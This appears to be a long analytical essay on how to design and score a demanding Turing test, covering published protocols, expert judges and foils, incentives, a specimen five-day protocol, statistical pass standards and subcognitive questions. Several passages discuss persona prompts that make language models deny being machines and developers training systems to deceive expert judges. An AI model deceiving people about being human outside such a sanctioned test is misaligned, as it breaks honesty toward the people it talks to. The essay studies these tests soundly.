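*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, discusses a related Metaculus question that has four criteria for a weaker kind of general AI. The post rates the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. This is a good argument, since a judge can notice a weak answer and press on it, whereas a benchmark's questions stay the same however the machine answers.

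### A protocol with control panels

*Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* proposes a laboratory procedure based on the Metaculus idea. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that a language model wrote or heavily shaped, so the protocol carries little authority, but it addresses some problems that the other proposals leave to the organizers.

At least 30 judges read answers from panels of four. Most panels consist of three people and a machine, but at least one in three is a control panel of four people. The judges know only that a panel may contain zero to four machines. The control panels show how often judges flag people as machines. If judges regularly flag the best human writer, for example, they are reacting to good prose rather than to signs of a machine. The machine passes if judges flag it no more often, by a statistical test, than they flag people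 in the control panels.

The protocol is much weaker as an interrogation because the judges can't ask questions. A separate group of three to five people writes 10 to 15 questions in advance, and the judges read and rate the answers. Like an anonymous written exam, this procedure would leave out the follow-up questions that made Turing's oral exam about the sonnet so hard to bluff through.

### From conversation to work

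Other researchers want to widen the test beyond conversation. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) propose letting the judge ask a witness to build a website, place an online order or make a video. They also suggest giving the machine and the foil access to the internet and to other AI systems. Their judges would have experience in detecting language models, and their foils could be experts in a field, such as software engineering.

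In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the judge designs several days of work. The test subject, either a computer or a skilled professional, gets a machine with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call center operator and then takes calls while receiving continuing feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

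Despite its name, Ng's test measures the ability to do work, while the others wholly or mainly measure imitation. A machine taking Ng's test has no reason to hide that it is a machine, make typing errors or pretend to be bad at arithmetic. Ng argues that the Loebner Prize rewarded simulated typing errors, perhaps more than intelligence, and that developers now mainly want systems that do economically useful work.

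Ng keeps one important feature of Turing's game, the judge's freedom. Developers can tune a system to a published benchmark, at least indirectly, but they can't prepare it for tasks the judge hasn't revealed. A reader in the discussion thread *The Batch* doubts that any test a person designs can be new enough to rule out familiar patterns. That doubt is fair for Ng's own example of call center work, which is common and well documented. Success in a single occupation would also be weak evidence of generality, and Ng doesn't specify how many tasks or judges a test should include.

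An AI system's ability to imitate people can be a poor guide to how much useful work it does. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by the Samotsvety group, points out that people might still be able to identify an AI system long after it had transformed the economy. Conversely, a system that passed an adversarial test might have little economic effect, perhaps because it cost too much to run.

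Some researchers reject both kinds of test. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research center at the University of Cambridge, summarizes an article in *Science* that objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. The objection also applies to Ng's test, which uses a human worker as the standard.

| Proposal | Duration | Judges | Foils | Permitted questions | What it tests |
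|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Kapor | 2 hours per interview, 24 hours per trial | 3, chosen by a committee | 3 strangers to the judges | No stated limits, by text chat | Imitation |
| Metaculus, long test | At least 2 consecutive hours | AI experts, number open | AI experts, number open | Any format that includes natural language | Imitation |
| *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* | 10 to 15 written questions | At least 30 members of the public | 3 per panel, or 4 in a control panel | Written in advance, no follow-up by judges | Imitation and quality of answers |
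| Rahimov and colleagues | Longer than current tests, length open | Experienced at detecting language models | Possibly experts in a field | Conversation, images, voice and practical tasks | Imitation across many skills |
| Ng | Several days | A judge who designs the tasks | A skilled professional, for comparison | Any work a remote employee could do | Ability to do a job |

### Expert or lay judges

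*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the San Diego study, calls for longer tests, expert judges and incentives. Lay judges can show whether a machine would deceive the public, but experts are more likely to find its weaknesses.

Turing did not want experts on machines on his 1952 jury. One possible objection to such experts is that they may be biased against the machine, which would distort a two-party test. This bias matters much less in a three-party test, because an expert determined to vote against the machine still has to work out which witness is the machine.

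Judges may need more than professional knowledge of AI. The AI experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues were no better than other people at recognizing human answers. A proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would use a qualifying phase to identify the people who are best at telling machines from humans, and only they would judge the machines in the main phase.

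This seems preferable to selecting judges by job title, but a short qualifying phase would admit lucky guessers. If 100 people guessed at random in ten three-party games each, five or six would get at least eight right. Organizers could remove most of these guessers with another round, which should use different models because a judge may have learned only the habits of one chatbot.

### Ordinary or expert foils

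A Turing test depends more on competence and less on acting when the foil is an expert rather than an ordinary person. A machine that can discuss tax law, organic chemistry and medieval Portuguese will look suspicious next to an ordinary foil, so it has to feign ignorance. Next to an expert, it can show its knowledge of at least one field, and the judge can question both witnesses about that field in depth.

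Expert foils could also mislead the judge, because someone who writes careful, well-organized explanations for a living may sound like a chatbot. Control panels would measure this problem.

Metaculus instead requires knowledge of how AI systems fail. A foil with this knowledge can choose to do things that a language model does badly. This requirement would be difficult to combine with Kurzweil's rule that the foils must be strangers to the judges, because people who study AI systems professionally tend to know each other, or at least each other's work.

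Judges and foils benefit from some shared background, as the San Diego students did when they asked each other about the campus. Organizers could recruit both from the same profession or region but from different employers, and give the developers the same facts about that background beforehand.

### Paying people to win

Foils in a short online study have little reason to make an effort. Under Kurzweil's rules, foils are instructed to respond in as human a way as possible but aren't rewarded for succeeding.

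Rahimov and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and ran two kinds of game with the same language model. In the simple game, the judge had one chat window and two minutes, and earned a flat fee of 50 cents. In the enhanced game, the judge had five minutes and two chat windows, one with the machine and one with a human foil. The judge and the foil both took a quiz on their instructions, and each earned a 50-cent bonus if the judge was right.

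When the model had instructions to act human, judges were right in 18 of 41 simple games (44%) and 22 of 31 enhanced ones (71%). Without those instructions, they were right in 28 of 41 (68%) and 27 of 29 (93%).

The improvement was large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the bonus, because Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, the format, the pay and the screening of participants together. The witness in the simple game was also always a machine, so a judge who suspected everybody would have scored 100%. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was several hundred times smaller than the LLaMa model in the San Diego tests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how current systems would do in a demanding test.

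Rahimov and colleagues acknowledge that money may also encourage strategic guessing. A judge who guesses immediately in a three-party game still earns the bonus half the time. A larger bonus could also lead a judge and a foil who both profit from a correct verdict to agree on a password beforehand. Organizers can prevent most of this collusion by recruiting judges and foils separately, pairing them at random and keeping them apart.

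### One sitting or several days

One reason long tests are rare, according to *X-TURING* (2024), is that they exhaust people. The paper proposes generating part of the dialogue with software and replacing live questioning with questionnaires. This saves labor, but the judge can no longer respond to what a witness has just typed.

Minutes are also an imperfect measure of length, since people read, think and type at different speeds. Temtsin and colleagues warn that a machine can "steal time" by writing long answers, which leave the judge time for fewer questions. They advise researchers who have to book a room to allow at least 44 minutes per game. That would have been enough for 97% of their games between a man and a woman, the kind in which judges took longest. A demanding test needs far more time, because the judge should be able to explore a subject, leave it and come back to it.

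Spreading the test over several days has advantages over a single longer sitting. Between sessions, judges can rest, reread the conversation, notice contradictions and prepare new questions. A person also has a life between sessions, which judges can ask about. Judges can test what a witness remembers too, but they have to interpret the results carefully. People forget much of what they typed a few days earlier, so a witness who can repeat it word for word looks more suspicious than one who can't.

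The drawback is that organizers can't control what happens overnight. A foil might ask a chatbot how to sound human, and a developer might read the transcripts and adjust the machine. Such interference is much easier to prevent in a single sitting.

### What judges may ask and send

Even a long Turing test can be easy if the judge has to be polite and keep to one subject. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* describes the first Loebner contest, held in Boston in November 1991. The organizers recruited ten judges, and the human witnesses, through a newspaper advertisement that required little beyond typing ability. Judges had to stay on the assigned topic and respond as they would in a conversation with another person, while referees watched for violations. These rules excluded trick questions and abrupt changes of subject, which were the easiest ways to expose the programs of the time.

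A demanding test should not restrict what the judge may ask. Turing's examples include a sum and a chess problem, so a judge could reasonably set a logic puzzle or teach the witness a new game. The human foils should be free to refuse questions about their health or home address, but a machine can then refuse such questions too.

It is less clear whether the test should include files, voice and video. Kurzweil's rules permit only text messages of the kind people exchanged in 2001. Files and shared tasks give the judge more to examine, because a witness has to interpret a photograph or correct a spreadsheet instead of just talking about it. Voice and video might expose a machine through an artificial tone or a flaw in a generated face, even if its answers were excellent, which is why Turing chose typed messages. Images and documents seem a sensible compromise for a test of intellectual ability.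 Voice and video are more relevant for testing whether a machine could impersonate someone on a call.

### Hiding speed and style

A language model can write a page in seconds, so software has to slow its replies, as it did in the San Diego games. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* proposes holding every answer, human or machine, for 15 minutes, or 45 minutes for a long one. This removes speed as a clue, but at 15 minutes per answer a judge would get only 32 answers from a witness in an eight-hour day. Delays based on how fast people read and type would keep the conversation at a normal pace.

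The protocol also has an AI system from another developer rewrite everybody's style and formatting. This has some appeal because judges rely heavily on writing style and often misread it, but style is also part of what a person contributes to a conversation. After the rewrite, the judge would be comparing two machine-written texts, one of them based on a person's ideas. Any change of emphasis or loss of humor would probably remove evidence that favored the foil. It is better to leave the messages alone and choose judges who look beyond typos.

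### Systems built for the test

Most commercial chatbots say they are AI systems when asked. A test that doesn't let developers change this measures company policy as much as ability. But if developers are allowed to change everything, they can produce another Eugene Goostman, a program that could do little besides avoid questions.

Gonçalves would exclude any machine engineered to pass the test. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* also bans special training and admits only the version that customers get. Kurzweil's rules allow any hardware and software, as long as it contains no biological person or neurons.

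On Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market about a high-quality Turing test, one commenter predicts that nobody will ever train an AI system to lie as much as the test would require. If so, a machine could fail even though developers could have built one that would pass. The prediction may be too strong, since persona prompts already make models deny being machines for an hour or less. But a company that sells trustworthy assistants has a reason not to advertise a system that can deceive experts for days.

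Banning developers from preparing a system for the test made more sense when tests were short and tricks could succeed. Evasion should stop working in a long test with skilled judges, so the ban is less necessary. Organizers could let developers train and prompt the system as they like, provided they finish before they learn who the judges are and publish their methods afterwards.

### Keeping other AI systems out

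If a human foil secretly copies answers from a chatbot, the judge has to choose between two machines and can do little better than guess. This would raise the machine's win rate even if the machine was unconvincing. If a judge pastes both conversations into detection software, the machine's win rate would be too low, because the result would depend partly on the software.

Kurzweil's rules exclude help from machines by defining a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, including by "the use of an external computer". This probably looked like a precaution against brain implants in 2002, but today it would rule out a human foil who has a chatbot open in another window. Rahimov and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, giving both witnesses access to other AI systems. Their version might be closer to how people now work, but it would compare a machine with a person helped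 by a machine.

The rules of a test are hardest to enforce online. Rahimov and colleagues found that some participants tried to get around their procedure to collect the fee, despite a quiz and a warning system. Jones and Bergen blocked pasting in their chat windows, which prevents the quickest form of copying but not retyping. Temtsin and colleagues watched participants by camera in separate rooms at the university, but still discarded eight games because participants had misunderstood their roles. A test with large bonuses probably needs at least supervised rooms and computers that run only the chat program.

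### A specimen five-day protocol

The following protocol is an illustration. It combines elements of the published proposals with some new details, and nobody has tried it.

The organizers recruit twelve judges, twelve human foils and a few reserves. Each judge spends the week with the same two witnesses, a foil and a separate copy of the machine, and knows that exactly one of them is human. The copies can't exchange information. The test produces twelve independent verdicts per week, and the organizers repeat it if their scoring rule requires more.

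Judges are people who study or test language models for a living. To qualify, they play two rounds of 20 three-party games, with different models in each round. Each game lasts 15 minutes. A candidate must get at least 15 of the 20 verdicts right in each round. Someone who guessed would pass a single round about one time in 50.

The human foils are nurses, schoolteachers and software engineers who have never met the judges. They spend half a day learning how language models fail. Foils tell the truth but may keep identifying details private. The machine invents a character with the same occupation as the foil it competes against. Judges and foils receive a fee for the week. If the verdict is correct, the judge and the foil each receive a bonus equal to that fee.

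Each day has two sessions of two hours, with both chat windows open. Over five days, a judge has 20 hours for questioning, or ten hours per witness if they divide the time evenly. Ten hours is five times as long as an interview in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. Judges may ask anything at any time, but each day also has a set activity.

| Day | Activity | What it gives the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Open conversation about the witness's life and work | Details to check later in the week |
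| Tuesday | A case from the witness's occupation, with documents and photographs | Evidence of practical experience |
| Wednesday | A newly invented game, whose rules the judge explains and later changes | Evidence of how the witness learns |
| Thursday | A joint project, such as planning an event on a small budget | Evidence of initiative and of how the witness handles disagreement |
| Friday | Further questions about any earlier day, then the verdict | Evidence of what the witness remembers and forgets |

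Participants exchange text, images and documents, but not voice or video. A message may have at most 1,000 characters unless the judge asks for more, so that no witness can use up the time with long answers. Software delays the machine's replies to match the foils' reading and typing speeds, which the organizers measured in rehearsal.

Judges and foils sit in separate supervised buildings and hand in their phones. Their computers run only the chat program and simple tools for viewing and editing files. The machine being tested has no internet access either. Everyone goes home in the evening, on the condition that they don't discuss the test or prepare for it with an AI system. The organizers can't fully enforce this, but they can make sure people type all their questions and answers under supervision.

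Developers may train and prompt their system specifically for the test. They must finish two weeks before the organizers assign the judges, and from then on no employee may change the system or read the conversations. The machine may keep notes and work on them overnight. After the test, the organizers publish the prompt, a description of the training and, with the participants' consent, the transcripts.

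Every evening, each judge writes down a provisional verdict, a confidence rating and reasons, and seals them. On Friday, each judge gives a final verdict. The sealed verdicts would show on which day the judges identified the machine, if they did, and whether the later days made them more accurate or only more confident.

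## What result would count as a pass?

There is no agreed pass mark for a Turing test, and the same result can pass by one standard and fail by another. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported that judges in a two-party test called GPT-4 human in 54% of games and real people human in 67%. GPT-4 easily beat the 30% that some writers take from Turing's forecast. It also met the standard Jones and Bergen had chosen beforehand, because its score was too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. But it failed by the standard of doing as well as a person, because judges called it human significantly less often than they did real people.

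The organizers of a demanding test need to choose a standard before they recruit anyone, because it determines how many verdicts they need.

### The 30% mark

Turing's 30% figure was only a forecast, as *Who are you?* (2026) also points out, and it would be a poor standard because judges' errors depend heavily on the format. Without instructions to act human, the small model that Rahimov and colleagues tested fooled judges in 32% of the simple games, which would be a pass, but in only 7% of the enhanced ones, which had a foil and a bonus.

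In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), judges accepted some versions of GPT-4 as human in at least 30% of games, but no version matched the 66% for real people. ELIZA did better than several of the GPT-4 versions.

Even a 50% pass rate is an arbitrary threshold in a two-party test, and GPT-3.5 reached exactly that rate in the 2024 experiment. It is fairer to compare a model's pass rate with how often the same judges identify real people as human, a comparison that a three-party test includes by design.

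### Why "no better than chance" is a weak standard

In their three-party study, Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. A win rate is significantly below 50%, at the usual 5% level, if one that low would occur less than one time in 20 when judges were only guessing. A pass doesn't show that the judges were guessing, because there may have been too few games to detect that they weren't.

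LLaMa-3.1 with the persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, or 45%. The 95% interval, the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with that score, runs from about 36% to 55%. The undergraduates may have had no ability to spot LLaMa, or they may have been able to spot it 64% of the time. LLaMa passed either way. (Jones and Bergen print a p-value of 0.08 for this comparison, although their test statistic of −0.96 corresponds to about 0.17. Neither is below 0.05.)

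This standard is also easier to meet in a smaller experiment. A machine that judges caught in eight games out of ten would pass, because guessing would do at least that well 5.5% of the time, so the result is not quite significant. ChatGPT-4 clearly failed the small experiment, losing nine games of ten, but it would have passed with one more win.

A recent claim of a pass rests on this standard. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They had predicted that the judges would beat chance, because Finnish is much rarer than English in the text that models learn from. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 counted as undecided because the judge chose the lowest confidence level. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the model passed.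 If the undecided verdicts count as half right, the result is compatible with judges being right 35% to 68% of the time.

The Finnish judges weren't all guessing, either. They also gave a verdict after every question, and Segersven and Henttonen sorted these verdicts by the kind of evidence the judge relied on. Judges were wrong more often than right when they went by language, such as colloquial expressions, but the reverse was true when they looked for known weaknesses of language models. An average near 50% can result from errors and successes that cancel out.

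### Equivalence within a margin

An equivalence test shifts the burden of proof to the machine. The organizers first state a margin, such as ten percentage points either side of 50%. With that margin, the machine passes only if two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, rule out both a win rate of 40% or less and a win rate of 60% or more. A small experiment counts against the machine because its confidence interval will be too wide to fit inside the margin.

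The result depends on the margin, so organizers could be tempted to choose one that suits their data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a paper on what language models can report about their own workings, avoids this by calculating the tightest margin that the data support. Applied to a win rate, the calculation is:

tightest margin = distance of the win rate from 50% + 1.645 × standard error

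The standard error measures how much the win rate would vary by chance between repetitions of the experiment. For LLaMa against the undergraduates it is 4.8 points, so the upper bound is 4.6 + 1.645 × 4.8, or about 12.5 points. The data therefore show that the judges' accuracy was within 12.5 points of guessing, but not that it was within 10 points.

*BEAGLE* (2026) applies an equivalence test to a program that imitates students' work. Of 852 verdicts by 71 people on whether a piece of work was real, 52.8% were correct. The p-value was 0.053, so one more correct verdict would have changed the result from "no better than chance" to "better than chance". An equivalence test is much less sensitive to one verdict. It showed that the judges' ability to tell real work from imitations was within the stated margin, with a p-value of 0.038.

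Ten points is a fairly generous margin. A judge who is right 60% of the time is unreliable alone, but if 25 such judges made errors independently, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time. Real judges share misconceptions, so a panel would probably do worse. Still, a machine that one judge can barely tell from a human may be fairly easy for a panel to identify.

Equivalence also does not show that the machine's text is the same as a person's. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out that judges might do no better than chance either because the texts contain no usable difference or because the judges miss it. To separate these explanations, they showed judges pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. People were only modestly better than chance at telling GPT-5's answers from human ones. A simple statistical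 model, using features such as punctuation and typing errors, was right 92.5% of the time, and GPT-5 itself was a much better judge than the people were. The judges could not ask follow-up questions, as they could in a conversation. But the result shows that a score near 50% may reflect the limits of the judges, which is a good reason to recruit skilled ones.

### How many verdicts a test needs

To calculate the size of a test, the organizers must decide which errors they can tolerate. The figures below use a one-sided 5% level, which means that judges who are only guessing have a 5% chance of appearing to do better. They also use 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If judges are right with probability p, the number of verdicts needed to show that they beat chance is approximately

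n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For judges who are right 75% of the time, this is ((0.82 + 0.36) / 0.25)², or about 23 verdicts. For judges who are right 60% of the time, the numerator hardly changes but the denominator falls to 0.10, so the number rises to about 153.

If the true win rate is exactly 50%, showing equivalence within ten percentage points requires a sample of about 214, calculated as 0.25 × [(1.645 + 1.28) / 0.10]². The formula uses 1.28 instead of 0.84 because the machine has to pass two tests and could fail either one by chance.

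| What the organizers want to show | Verdicts | Judge-hours at two hours per witness |
|---|---|---|
| Judges beat chance, when they are right 75% of the time | 23 | 92 |
| Judges beat chance, when they are right 60% of the time | 153 | 612 |
| Win rate is above 40%, when it is really 50% | 155 | 620 |
| Win rate is between 40% and 60%, when it is really 50% | 214 | 856 |
| Win rate is between 45% and 55%, when it is really 50% | 857 | 3,428 |

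The human foils add half as many hours again, since each verdict takes two hours of a foil's time.

For a fixed number of judge-hours, longer tests therefore produce fewer verdicts and a less precise result. The specimen five-day protocol produces twelve verdicts a week, at 20 judge-hours each. At least ten of the twelve must be right to beat chance at the 5% level. Judges who are right 90% of the time would manage this in about nine weeks out of ten, but judges who are right 75% of the time would do so in only about four out of ten. One week is enough to expose a machine that experts nearly always recognize. Demonstrating success takes much longer, since it would take about 13 weeks to reach 155 verdicts and 18 weeks to reach 214.

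### Repeated verdicts by the same judge

These calculations assume that the verdicts are independent. The easiest way to collect 150 verdicts is to ask 15 judges for ten each, but this would give less information than asking 150 judges for one each. A skilled judge tends to be right repeatedly, and a judge who believes that only people make typing errors will repeat the same mistake.

A standard correction for correlated verdicts divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of verdicts per judge and r is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if each judge gets every verdict right or every verdict wrong). With ten verdicts per judge and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 150 verdicts count as about 79 independent ones.

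Each judge in *BEAGLE* gave twelve verdicts, but the calculation treats all 852 as independent. If verdicts from the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value for equivalence would rise from 0.038 to about 0.11, and the program would no longer pass. Segersven and Henttonen handled this better by reducing the verdicts that judges gave after each question to one score per judge before analyzing them.

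Jones and Bergen's judges faced a different kind of machine in each five-minute game, so none met LLaMa with the persona more than once. The interval for its 108 games therefore doesn't have this problem. But their foils played several games, so one who wrote like a chatbot could have misled several judges.

One judge's opinion can't settle a Turing test, however distinguished the judge. Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that Turing's "average interrogator" is a mathematical abstraction, the combined judgment of many people. Turing's paper offers some support for this, since he imagined using several interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. A demanding test should therefore use as many judges as is practical and ask each for one verdict on the machine, because a second verdict from the same judge adds less new information than a verdict from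 a new judge.

### What a weak control adds

If judges do no better than chance, they may have been careless. This is unlikely in the study by Jones and Bergen, because judges seldom mistook ELIZA for a human. The Finnish test had no such control, which makes its result harder to interpret.

But ELIZA is so weak that an experiment can pass the ELIZA check and still be far too small to detect a better imitation. The undergraduates were right about ELIZA 82% of the time. Detecting that accuracy would take about 13 verdicts, compared with 153 for judges who are right 60% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that critics can always demand a more challenging baseline.

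A useful control would be only slightly worse than the machine being tested. Organizers could use an older model with the same persona, or the same model with a weaker prompt. If judges caught the control but not the main machine, the result would mean much more than a victory over ELIZA. The drawback is that such a control needs almost as many games as the machine itself.

### What a win rate above 50% means

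GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% is much stronger evidence than a score that can't be distinguished from 50%. Careless judges can't produce a win rate reliably above 50%, because guessing gives 50% on average, and a small experiment makes such a rate harder to establish. Jones and Bergen say they know of nobody who has proposed requiring one for a pass.

Requiring a win rate well above 50% would be odd, because a machine that was exactly like a person would fail. A win rate that high means that the machine fits the judges' idea of a human better than the human does, so the judges must be misreading some difference between the two. Zhao and colleagues found a clear case of this when they used GPT-4 as the judge. It had to pick the human answer from each pair, and it picked the machine's answer more often than chance because it associated longer answers with people and the machine's answers were usually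 longer.

Jones and Bergen consider the objection that a machine that differs significantly from people has failed a test of indistinguishability, even if it differs by doing "better". They reply that people also differ from each other, so if two people competed as witnesses, judges might well prefer one consistently, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. This is a reasonable defense of calling GPT-4.5's result a pass, but it also means the result measures how convincing the machine is rather than how closely it resembles a typical person.

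An equivalence test would fail GPT-4.5 for being too convincing. If the purpose is to test whether judges can catch the machine, only the lower limit matters, so the machine should pass if the data rule out a win rate of 40% or less. This seems the best standard for a demanding test because it puts the burden of proof on the machine and needs about 155 verdicts instead of 214.

The table below applies the standards to five results from three-party tests, at the 5% level.

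| Result | Win rate | At least 30% | Not significantly below 50% | Significantly above 50% | Shown to be between 40% and 60% | Shown to be above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona, undergraduates | 69% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LLaMa, persona, 15 minutes | 56% | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| LLaMa, persona, undergraduates | 45% | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt, Prolific volunteers | 42% | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
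| GPT-4-Turbo, Canterbury | 3% | No | No | No | No | No |

The fourth row shows how lenient the usual standard is. Judges were right about GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt in 58% of games, but it still passed because 76 games were too few to distinguish that rate from chance.

### As good as a man who imitates a woman

The standard in Turing's paper, the error rate in the game between a man and a woman, has an advantage over 50% because it compares one impostor with another. In the ordinary three-party test, a machine that must lie about itself competes with a person who can tell the truth.

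The weakness of Turing's benchmark is that the pass mark depends on how well the men act. If judges caught 80% of the men, a machine caught 80% of the time would pass. The Canterbury judges were right 43% of the time in this game, with a 95% interval from 28% to 59%. Because that range includes 50%, Temtsin and colleagues concede that they can't choose between the two benchmarks on statistical grounds. They prefer Turing's because it is closer to his paper.

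Comparing the two games also costs more, because organizers have to estimate two error rates instead of comparing one with a fixed number. To detect a difference between judges who are right 50% of the time in one game and 60% in the other, they need about 305 games of each kind, or 610 in all, which is four times the 153 required with a fixed mark. They can't save money by reusing the Canterbury figure, because another group of judges might be better or worse at catching the men.

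### The arithmetic of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Under Kurzweil's rules, only three judges decide each trial. To pass, the computer must convince two of them that it is human and receive a median rank at least equal to that of two of the three human foils.

Suppose the computer is truly indistinguishable, so that each judge's ranking is random. Without ties, it has to finish in the top two of four, which has a probability of one half. Ties raise its chance because an equal median is good enough. If the judges rank independently, the candidates in second and third place have equal medians in 2 cases out of 9, and the last three all have equal medians in 1 case out of 36. On average, 2 + 2/9 + 1/36 = 2.25 of the four candidates therefore meet the standard, so the computer's chance is 2.25/4, or about 56%.

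The labels can lower this figure but not raise it. The chance stays at 56% if each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, because any computer that passes on rank then also passes on labels. More suspicious judges would reduce it. In the 2024 experiment, real people were judged human 67% of the time. If each of three judges accepted a candidate with that probability, the candidate would convince at least two of them about 75% of the time.

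A perfect imitation would thus fail a single trial nearly half the time, and a much worse one could pass. If each judge ranked the computer last half the time, twice as often as chance, and otherwise put it in one of the other three places at random, the computer would still have a 30% chance of passing on rank.

The rules don't say how the committee should combine the trials in a session, and the chance of a pass depends heavily on that choice. In a session of three independent trials, the indistinguishable computer has an 18% chance of passing if it must pass all three, 59% if it must pass at least two, and 92% if one is enough. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money, and a pass in any session wins him the bet. The Long Now Foundation doesn't have to conduct more than two of these early sessions. If it conducts two, and the computer must pass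 two of the three trials in a session, then even the worse computer, which each judge ranks last half the time, has about a 52% chance of winning Kurzweil the bet over all three sessions.

The long test on Metaculus has a more lenient rule. With five foils, a machine that every judge ranked second to last would pass.

The committee for the bet still has to write the procedures, and three trials is only the minimum. The committee could run many more, with new judges each time, and decide beforehand how many the computer must pass in total. Eight hours of interviews per judge would make this expensive, but longer interviews can't make up for having only three judges.

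## How can expert judges tell a machine from a person?

An expert judge can look for abilities the witness lacks, abilities no single person would have, and writing habits that are unusual in people. Any of these can reveal a machine, but some have little to do with intelligence. Which ones a judge finds depends on the questions and on the judge's practice with machine-written text.

### Questions that draw on a human life

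The psychologist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that a well-prepared judge could always identify the machine. He observed that people answer many questions from a network of mostly unconscious associations, which they build up over a lifetime in a human body and a human culture. He called questions that reveal this network "subcognitive". A computer that hadn't lived such a life would lack the associations, so enough of these questions would expose it.

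In one of French's examples, the judge asks the witness to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible the invented word "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. French expects most people to find it rather sweet for the bear, because it sounds a bit like "cuddly", and hopeless for the star. In another example, the judge says "Rate dry leaves as hiding places". Most people immediately think of children hiding in piles of leaves, though no definition of dry leaves mentions this. French suggests a rating of about 4.

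A single rating proves little, because tastes differ. Before the test, the judge puts 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people and averages their answers. Both witnesses then answer the same questions, and the judge picks the one whose ratings are closer to the averages as the human. French also proposed measuring how quickly witnesses recognize words, since people recognize "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread". That would be hard in a typed chat, where software delays the machine's replies and the judge can't measure fractions of a second.

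French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, extended the method to questions about the body. The witness presses both palms together, folds down the two middle fingers until their knuckles touch, and tries to separate each of the other pairs of fingertips. The ring fingers won't separate. A person finds this out in seconds, but a machine must have read about it or know a great deal about the muscles of the hand.

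### Can text replace experience?

Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer could find many human associations in text. His program used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to count how often words appear near each other. For "Flugly", it looked for capitalized words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear". After scaling, the ratings were 1 for the film star, 2 for an accountant in a comedy and 10 for the teddy bear, the same order French had given. But the star's rating was based on one page and the accountant's on four, and many of the 421 pages for the bear probably contained the name "Fluffy".

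French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the program on other questions. They asked 26 American students how well various words described lawyers, and the students gave their highest ratings to slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program rated slimeballs lowest. It also rated 20 first names as names for a father and as names for a mother. Each name got almost the same rating for both, and John was rated best for both. The words "father" and "mother" usually occur close together, so a program that only counts neighboring words can hardly distinguish them.

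French and Labiouse had another objection, which would apply to much better programs. The judge can try out her questions on the program beforehand and keep only those it answers badly. The program would then need human-like answers to every such question she could think of, so success on a few published examples would not be enough.

Eleven years later, French was less certain. In *Dusting off the Turing Test* (2012), he accepted that a machine with recordings of what millions of people had said, read and seen might build a network of associations similar enough to ours to pass. He also thought somebody had almost certainly done the finger experiment and might well have posted the result online. But in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, from the same year, he still expected no machine to pass in the foreseeable future, because judges would always find another quirk of human bodies or minds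 to ask about.

Language models weaken French's argument considerably. They have learned from far more text than Turney's program could search, and they take context into account, so they can rate John as an unlikely name for a mother. French's examples are now useless as test questions because they have been in print for decades. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least useful to judges, the opposite of what French's argument suggests. But their judges hadn't polled anybody or tried their questions on the models first, so the study didn't test his method.

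The method has a weakness that matters more now than in 1990. It works only if the human witness's ratings are closer to the average than the machine's. Suppose individual people's ratings typically differ from the average by two points, while a language model's ratings are within one point of it. Over 50 questions, the judge would almost certainly pick the model as the human. A judge who uses such ratings today should also check how much real people differ from the average, and be suspicious of a witness whose ratings almost never differ from it.

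### How much one question can test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that even a short question could test a great deal. His essay *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004; first published in 1985) uses an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A committee denies a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence", where "they" means the group. Changing "advocated" to "feared" makes "they" mean the committee. Grammar doesn't settle who is meant, so a reader has to know something about parades, permits and what officials worry about. The judge could have asked about any other part of life, so a machine that reliably gets such questions right must know a great deal that the judge never asks about.

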